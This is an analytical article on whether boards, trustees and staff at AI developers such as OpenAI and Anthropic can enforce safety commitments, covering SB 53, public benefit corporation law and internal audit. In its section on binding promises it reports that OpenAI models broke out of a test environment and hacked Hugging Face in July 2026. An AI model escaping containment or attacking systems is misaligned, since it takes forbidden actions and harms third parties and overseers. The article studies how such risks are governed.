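# Internal safety governance at AI companies: can boards and employees hold a developer to its safety commitments?

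## Safety commitments and the people inside a company who could enforce them

Internal safety governance consists of the people and procedures inside an artificial intelligence company that determine how much danger the company will accept from its own models and check whether it keeps its commitments. It mostly concerns the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These developers have made public promises about testing, securing, releasing and pausing their models, and legislators have begun to attach penalties to some of those promises. The laws are new, and California was still deciding how to implement the statute it passed in September 2025 more than a year later, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Much of the enforcement therefore falls to directors, safety staff and other employees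 of the companies that made the promises. They face commercial pressure from revenue, investors, rivals and their own shares to release models sooner or spend less on safety.

### What the promises look like

A safety commitment is a public promise by a developer about how it will test, secure, release or pause its models. Most of these promises appear in a safety framework, a published document that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Governments encouraged the practice, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 firms agreed to publish frameworks (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024).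 More organisations joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which commits them to testing before release. They agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate each new frontier model unless it counts as no more dangerous than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

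The plainest promise to pause is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Promises to fund safety work tend to be looser. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the Seoul signatories agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to their internal accountability and governance frameworks, a phrase that sets no amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them.

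These promises differ greatly in how hard they are to keep. A report takes staff time, while a pause could let a competitor take the lead, so a pause is a much harder test of whether anyone inside can make the company keep its word. The promises also differ in how easily anyone could detect a breach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most hedge important steps such as pausing with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such wording makes it hard for an employee to show that the company has broken a commitment.

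### Promises that bind and promises a company may rewrite

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, Kodama and Chen note. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold. Only the state, through its Attorney General, can sue for the fine, and private citizens have no right to sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act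 Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The statute lets a developer materially change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company must therefore follow its current framework, but it can decide most of what that framework says. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A company can also keep some promises out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the statute and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain "our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic may rewrite a promise that appears only in the RSP without changing the framework. SB 53 may still cover the RSP in part, since it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer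 manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could therefore break the law by lying about a voluntary policy, even if the law allows it to abandon that policy.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is that SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and relying on a general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture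 that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The law also binds a company's directors and trustees directly. They owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for a stated party or purpose rather than for themselves. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs, so their directors can legally put safety ahead of some profit, though PBC status alone does not determine how much.

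### Who could enforce a promise from inside

Directors have the most power to enforce safety commitments because they can dismiss the chief executive. At some developers, another body can replace the directors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has this power at OpenAI, and at Anthropic a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. But directors and trustees meet only from time to time and depend on the information management sends them. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide what to develop or release. The board and the trustees receive that decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the dangers that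 other companies' models pose anyway.

Safety teams run the tests, build the safeguards and draft the risk assessments, so they are usually the first to know that a model has done something alarming or that a deadline has slipped. Outsiders often cannot tell how much these teams can decide. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. A safety team without a veto can still refuse to endorse an assessment, take the dispute to the board or resign. Resignations would deprive the developer of skills and damage its reputation, and it may struggle to recover either.

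Internal audit is a unit that reports to the board and checks whether the company's own controls work. Auditors do not decide whether to release a model, but they can examine records across the company and put their findings in writing, so directors cannot later claim they never saw them. Other dangerous industries use such units to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, but seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and a roughly annual review by an outside party. The outside review checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

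Other employees, from engineers to sales staff, decide little alone and mostly see only fragments of what the company knows. Management decides how much they see. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance. By version 3.4 it was promising the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Ordinary employees get their power from numbers and publicity. They can sign a petition, leave for a rival, or talk to a journalist or an official. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to management, a regulator or the public is a whistleblower, and the law prohibits retaliation for some such reports.

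### Four conditions for holding a developer to its word

To hold a developer to a safety commitment, an insider must learn of a breach in time, have the power to stop it, be willing to use that power, and keep their position after using it. A safety researcher who knows about a breach but has no power to block it cannot enforce the commitment, and neither can a board with broad powers that learns of a release only after it has happened.

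A director's willingness to enforce a commitment can weaken for reasons other than greed. Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A director who believes this may in good conscience approve a release that the company once promised to withhold. Survival in the role matters for more than the director's salary, because a successor can reverse the decision. If a director halts a model and is replaced four days later by someone who releases it, the halt has delayed the release by only four days.

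No single person has to meet all four conditions. An engineer may have the knowledge and a board the power, in which case enforcement depends on information getting from one to the other. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and routes complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. The conditions also affect one another. People who expect to lose their jobs for objecting are less likely to object, and people who expect to be ignored may not bother to find out more.

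### Kept, changed openly or broken

A developer keeps a safety commitment when it does what the current wording requires. It changes a commitment openly when it announces and explains new wording before acting on it. It breaks a commitment when it acts against the current wording or drops it without saying so. Press reports and critics often confuse open changes with breaches, and companies have an interest in presenting a breach as a revision.

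Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its safety policy, which includes examples of commitments kept, breached and changed. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2024 it had admitted some breaches. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal. It then openly extended the interval to six months, which made the same delay permissible in future.

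The disputed case is the promise to pause, which Anthropic removed in version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund point out that the promise had always contained an escape clause. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version widened this to any case in which a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not follow, but concede that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the rewrite as a broken commitment. Anthropic made the change openly, with notice and reasons, but the critics' complaint still has force because Anthropic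 had let people believe that the promise was firmer than its text.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change shows that openly revising a commitment can come close to breaching it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. The sequence does not prove that the prospect of having to meet the obligation caused the change. However, Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite included that burdensome requirements tied to thresholds had given it a reason not to declare one crossed.

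When insiders can act depends on whether the company is breaking a commitment or changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. Anyone who wanted to hold the company to its old promise had to win the argument before the board approved the change, because afterwards there was no breach to report.

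### Why the evidence is lopsided

Successful safety interventions by insiders tend to stay private, while failures tend to leak. If a safety lead shows the chief executive a bad test result and the release slips by two weeks, the company has little reason to publicise how close it came to releasing the model, and the safety lead has no grievance to air. If the same person had lost the argument, resigned and gone to a newspaper, the episode would appear in accounts of the company. Disclosure rules also limit what the public learns. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' reports from public records requests, and the annual summaries that California officials must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. Anthropic promises to tell its board promptly when it substantiates an internal report of a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public. Known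 cases can also overstate insiders' success, because developers publicise the successes that suit them and some failures never leak. A count of known cases therefore cannot show how often insiders succeed. A well-documented case can still show which of the four conditions failed, or that a particular group once managed to stop something. The absence of any public dispute at a company is as consistent with quiet success as with staff having stopped objecting.

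## Theory: when an overseer inside a company can say no

Most theory of corporate governance, the study of who controls a company and whom they answer to, is about how to stop managers from neglecting shareholders. Safety commitments raise a different problem, because the overseer may have to refuse something that shareholders, managers and staff all want. The overseer can refuse only if it learns of a breach of the commitments, and whether the refusal holds depends on how badly those people can hurt the company.

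### Why control drifts back towards profit

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws lessons from OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors had no formal say. But the rules that bound the company did not bind its employees, and Matteo Gatti explains in a Jotwell review of the article that an investor such as Microsoft could hire the chief executive and his team directly. Tallarita likens this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. He adds that even a contract that perfectly prevented a company from chasing profit would leave it short of money, because investors would prefer rivals that stayed vague about the issue.

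Tallarita's warning concerns a more extreme case, an AI system that nobody can switch off. Contracts cannot foresee everything, so corporate law gives someone the right to make the final decision about a company's assets when the unexpected happens. That right is of little use over such a system, so he wants governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation. The warning does not apply to a promise to delay a release, since the company still controls the model, but his points about hiring and capital apply to any promise that costs money.

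The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning. A bidder offers a high price for a company's shares because it plans to run the business more profitably and less cleanly. Shareholders who dislike the plan sell anyway, because each holds too few shares to affect the outcome much and feels little responsibility for it. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the dirtier strategy themselves. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

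Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for example through unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted versions of this idea. The Harvard note objects that they guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers and suppliers of computing power partly in shares. The note calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any investor, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or their servers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

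The note describes its account of events at OpenAI as speculative. Staff may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because the directors explained themselves badly, and their threat to resign would look the same in either case. The note's structural point, that taking votes from shareholders does not reduce the leverage of staff and suppliers, holds whatever their motive. Anthropic's planned stock market listing will soon test this with public shareholders. Under the prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect most of the board. That structure would stop the hostile bidder Hart and Zingales describe, but it would not reduce the leverage of an engineer with a job offer from a rival.

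### A bargaining example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real company. A board values the working company at M and keeping a safety promise at S, on the same scale. If the board gives way, it has the company without the promise, which is worth M. If it insists, it gets S, but staff leave and destroy the company with probability q, so the expected value is (1 − q)M + S. The board does better by insisting only if

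S > qM.

Suppose M is 100 and S is 30, so the tipping point is q = 0.3. At q = 0.2 the board holds firm, because it risks an expected loss of 20 to secure something worth 30. At q = 0.9 the expected loss is 90, and the board yields. It has the same legal powers and cares equally about the promise in both cases.

Employee shares raise q because they give staff a personal reason to fight the promise. An engineer who expects a delay to cut the value of her shares by $1 million has a strong reason to oppose it. Shares can also discourage staff from leaving, since those who do often forfeit shares they have not yet earned. A rival's job offer weakens this effect, especially if the rival replaces the lost shares and will hire the whole team.

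The board acts on its own estimate of q, so a bluff can work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) described the staff's opposition to Altman's dismissal as "informal unionization" and suggested that it could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their boards. Directors who have seen another board back down will probably take the next threat more seriously.

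The formula also assumes that insisting secures the promise. If it does so only with probability p, the condition becomes pS > qM. With p = 0.5, the board that held firm at q = 0.2 now yields, because 15 is less than 20. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, give a reason to think p can be low. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Their decision harmed investors, as Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. It also achieved the opposite of what the directors wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to go on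 selling the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, and conclude that overseers who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. Their evidence is thin. They know of only three companies with such a sharp conflict between investors and overseers, and at Ben & Jerry's the two sides settled their differences in private for about two decades before the breakdown. Their argument about competitors is harder to dismiss. If only one or two developers have overseers who can refuse profitable work, other firms will take it up. The refusal then protects the public less than the board supposed, which lowers S in the example.

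Staff can use the same leverage to defend a promise. If managers expect to gain 30 by breaking it, and staff would destroy a company worth 100 by leaving, a probability above 0.3 that staff will leave is enough to deter the managers. Employees' power to leave therefore helps whichever side they take, but their shares give them a financial reason to take the profitable one.

The Harvard note discusses ways to weaken that pull. A developer could pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over three years. However, someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted could set easy targets. Some dangers may also appear long after the three years. A developer could instead raise money through bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, and pay staff in cash rather than shares. According to the note, not enough investors would be likely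 to buy such bonds.

### When safety pays

Safety and profit often do not conflict, though the bargaining example assumes they do. Tallarita's best hope for private governance was to "strike an alliance with the profit motive", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). A bank that builds a model into its systems will pay for one that does not leak its clients' data. A developer known for caution may find it easier to hire researchers who worry about the technology. A public accident could drive away customers and bring stricter laws.

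According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that commitment to its mission is a competitive advantage because it attracts talented staff, and lists drifting from the mission under competitive pressure as a business risk. A prospectus is partly a sales document, so this is weak evidence that a commitment to safety attracts staff. It may still help a director who wants to refuse a release, because the company has told its shareholders in writing that abandoning the mission could hurt them.

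The commercial case for safety weakens when the danger falls on people other than the customer. A software firm has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and it usually cannot check whether the refusal works. Competition weakens the case further. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether developers will reconsider their guardrails if open-source Chinese models answer whatever users ask.

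A pause is harder still to justify commercially, because the developer loses sales at once while the whole world shares the benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Market incentives can therefore support promises about reliability and data security, but they do little to support a promise to stop while rivals continue.

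### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's filings give a firmer measure of commercial pressure than press estimates of annualised revenue. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to press reports collected in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to the pressure, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

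Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, according to an amended filing and Tsai's extracts. Subtracting the first half leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, or roughly $184 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the maximum fine per violation under SB 53, about every eight minutes. Delaying a new model would cost less than $184 million a day, because customers would keep paying for existing models.

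Anthropic's obligations create a longer-lasting pressure. Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion in named contracts for computing power, which is 19 times the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz puts total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The payments are spread over years, but Anthropic can make them only if it keeps growing or raising money, and a long pause would threaten both. Customers also have leverage. Five of them supplied a quarter of nine-month revenue, newmoney reports, or more than $8 billion.

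Mowshowitz calculates, however, that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a pause of a few months would be unlikely to bankrupt it. A director who approved a dangerous release could plausibly argue that the company would otherwise have fallen behind a rival, but could not easily argue that it would have collapsed.

### Who can enforce a company's purpose in court

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, courts can do more to support a board that wants to resist this pressure than to compel one that doesn't. In the Boston 25 News report, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom to refuse an offer. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that, according to Gadinis, refusing would have breached the directors'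 duties, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have weighed other interests against the price.

Only shareholders can sue PBC directors for failing to balance those interests properly. The people the company affects cannot, according to the Harvard note. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue over the injury under ordinary law, but cannot sue to hold the directors to the company's public purpose. The public must therefore rely on shareholders, who have little reason to object to a release that makes money.

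A shareholder who did sue would probably struggle. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that discussed a model's dangers, recorded the discussion and released the model anyway would be hard to challenge. A separate doctrine makes directors liable for failing to oversee the company at all. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argues that the PBC form suits OpenAI especially badly. Delaware designed the form to protect directors who give up some profit for a public purpose. OpenAI started with a public purpose and added profit later, so the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission. A judge also has no standard for testing how directors balanced profit against a goal as broad as benefiting humanity.

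Other legal forms have different gaps. Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce duties in a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation, so members of the public have to rely on the attorney general to act for them. Anthropic's trust has no individual beneficiaries who could sue, but the company's legal advisers say the trust agreement allows suits by Anthropic and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The Harvard note observes that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

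Goldblatt doubts that corporate form matters as much as the people in charge. He compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted, while OpenAI, despite its more elaborate structure, did not visibly do so. He attributes Anthropic's resistance to its leaders' conviction. In the bargaining example, a leader with such conviction has a high S and will hold out at a higher q. However, a comparison of two companies cannot separate the effect of conviction from the effects of their other differences. A company also cannot guarantee that its next chief executive will share that conviction.

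### How a warning gets lost

Before any of this matters, the board has to find out. Suppose, again as an illustration, that staff notice 80 per cent of breaches, that half of those who notice report what they saw, and that managers pass half of the reports upward. The chance that a breach reaches the board is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Four out of five breaches never reach the directors, although staff notice most of them. Perfect detection would raise the share that reaches the board from 20% to only 25%, while a channel that took every report straight to the board would double it to 40%. This suggests that a developer with decent tests may gain more from shortening the reporting chain than from adding tests.

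In a real company these probabilities are linked, because staff who expect a manager to bury a report are less likely to write one. The chance of noticing a breach may also fall as models improve. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

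Chief executives can have reasons to withhold information from their boards. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model of boards in general, in which directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. In the model, a chief executive who can get advice from an AI system depends less on the board and has less reason to share information with it. Companies respond by making their boards less independent, which restores the flow of information but weakens supervision. The result is theoretical, but it suggests a trade-off for AI developers, because the independence that makes a director willing to stop a release may also make management less willing to tell that director about it. A board that has its own source of information inside the company can depend less on management.

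### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and many other large organisations divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first is the operating teams, which build and run the product and manage its dangers day to day. The second is a risk function, which sets rules, advises the operating teams and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. At an AI developer, engineers would train a model and run its safeguards, a risk team would set the danger thresholds and question the test results, and auditors would check whether both had followed the safety framework. Safety teams often do both first-line and second-line work, which leaves more problems for an independent third line to find.

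Jonas Schuett was among the first to propose internal audit for AI companies, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. He argued in 2024 that auditors could examine risks in the organisation that tests of a model would miss. Gomez and colleagues turn the idea into a set of design choices. Their auditors first study the company and its surroundings, then identify and assess its risks and list everything they could audit. From that list, the chief audit executive, who leads the unit, draws up a plan that the board must approve, so management cannot simply leave out an embarrassing subject. The auditors then carry out the reviews and report their findings.

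An audit can cover risks that a model test does not. A test may show that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but not whether a thief could copy the model, whether the monitoring system records misuse, or whether an executive overrode the release procedure. Current outside evaluations also cover little of the danger from models that a company uses internally before release. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks developers' wider controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who carries out the checks.

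The easiest audits to carry out don't examine the models themselves, where the danger lies. Gomez and colleagues rate reviews of governance, such as who may approve a release, as cheap, slow to go out of date and unlikely to delay a launch. Reviews of the models need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. A company that reviewed only its governance could obtain every required approval for a release that relied on a poor test. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would come too late to influence two or three releases. They consider quarterly, rapid and continuous reviews, which interrupt safety and development staff more often.

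Schuett himself warned that auditors' independence would be difficult to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders, and that auditors would need rare technical skills. An outside firm may be more independent, but giving it technical records creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and limits what each may see.

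Their paper is a proposal and does not measure whether audit changes decisions. In the reporting example, if auditors had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a breach and telling the board, the board's chance of learning of it would rise from 20 to roughly 44 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because auditors rely on many of the same records and people as everyone else. Even a well-informed board will give way if it thinks a ruinous walkout is 90 per cent likely, unless the auditors' report makes giving way risky too, for instance because directors expect a regulator to read it.

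## Legal documents: what boards and trustees are allowed to do

Directors need the legal power to stop a release, though those who have it may still give way if they fear a staff walkout. Charters, share terms and agreements with regulators show who has that power on paper. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can order the company to halt a release. At Anthropic, independent trustees choose most of the directors and have to work through them.

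### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. The restructuring agreements are a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. California secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, examines 20 of these commitments one by one. The lawyers consider the restructuring a major loss for the public and judge OpenAI's conduct as critics, but they cite the paragraph each term comes from.

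The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. "Sole" applies only to appointing, so the wording leaves open whether anyone else could remove a director. If ordinary shareholders could, a director who expected to cost them money would have to worry about being removed by them as well as by the Foundation.

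The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, or sell or merge important assets. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares, create new shares that vote on directors, or amend its charter to the Foundation's disadvantage. The limits on new shares stop the company from weakening the Foundation's control by issuing shares to someone else. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. The notice doesn't give them a veto, but it gives them time to object or go to court.

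Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, including the public benefit. The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to set shareholders' financial interests aside on safety and security and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Suppose a month's delay would cost shareholders $500 million and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. An ordinary PBC's directors could decide that the reduction was not worth the money, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the money.

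Directors could still consider much of OpenAI's commercial interest by linking it to the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Both are arguments about the mission, so the rule permits them. The rule excludes only the crudest commercial reasons for a release, and a director who sincerely believes that OpenAI's success is good for humanity can still approve almost anything that helps OpenAI succeed. People outside the boardroom could not easily tell whether a director was acting on that belief or for shareholders.

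The agreements also commit the PBC to the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. Under the Charter, if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI must stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now views this promise. Until OpenAI explains who would judge a rival's values and how close to AGI the rival must be, its directors can always say that no rival has qualified.

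### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the Foundation's board, oversees how the PBC develops and deploys models. A contract gives it the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested two delays. Its power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trustees because it can act without first persuading the PBC's board or replacing anyone.

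The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not the PBC's, but has full rights to observe the PBC's board meetings. An observer can hear the discussion and question what management says, but cannot vote. Enforcement depends partly on learning of a problem in time, and observing helps with that only if the problem is raised at those meetings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

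A committee of part-time directors would struggle to examine a model's test results without help, so a separate Support and Services Agreement requires the PBC to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no charge. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description fits poorly with an agreement that gives a Foundation committee final authority over safety, but Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his answer does not prove that the Foundation neglects oversight.

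The arrangement also makes the overseer depend on the company for its staff. A safety engineer on loan to the committee may expect to return to the PBC and hesitate to recommend blocking a former manager's product. The Foundation could afford to hire its own experts instead, since its stake in the PBC is worth close to $200 billion.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation's board voted on whether to dismiss the PBC's directors for releasing a dangerous model, nearly all its members would be voting on their own dismissal. The overlap ensures that the Foundation's directors know what the PBC's board knows, but it also means that they have already taken part in the decision they are supposed to review.

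The restructuring agreements address the overlap in two modest ways. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI also had until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have at least one more director who served only on the Foundation's board. It had not designated one by September, and the two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. A second Foundation-only director could give Kolter an ally and a witness, but the two would still be far short of a majority.

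A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and so must every member of its audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees. The board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board can easily meet the rule if it considers everyone but managers independent. A director whose own firm relies on OpenAI's models could count as independent and still lose from a halt.

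The same overlap affects the SSC. The agreements require the committee to exist and specify its powers and the kind of director who may chair it, but they do not appear to guarantee that its members keep their seats. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, and no term listed in Not For Private Gain stops the Foundation's board from replacing a member who blocks a release.

### What OpenAI has not published

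The PBC's directors must put the mission first "in respect of safety and security issues", and the SSC has a right of approval over actions "relating to safety and security". OpenAI has not published the contract behind that right or its interpretation of the phrase. The release of a new model surely counts. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a cut in the safety team's budget, the use of an unreleased model inside the company, or OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which Not For Private Gain asks about specifically. On a narrow reading, the directors could treat most decisions that affect safety as ordinary business and weigh shareholders' financial interests again.

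The committee's written mandate is also private. It is in a Unanimous Written Consent, a resolution that all the Foundation's directors signed. OpenAI has not published the Support and Services Agreement or the details of its conflict of interest policy either. It last updated its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework does not mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment, so an employee who consulted it to find out who could halt a release would not learn that the SSC has the clearest right to do so.

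Because of this secrecy, Not For Private Gain could not check many of the commitments. Its lawyers judged OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 and presumed it was complying with eight more because they saw no sign of a breach. They considered three potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain. The other two were not yet due. The three potential breaches concern the mission-only rule, the duty to supply staff and the independence of the board, which are among the terms that matter most when safety costs money.

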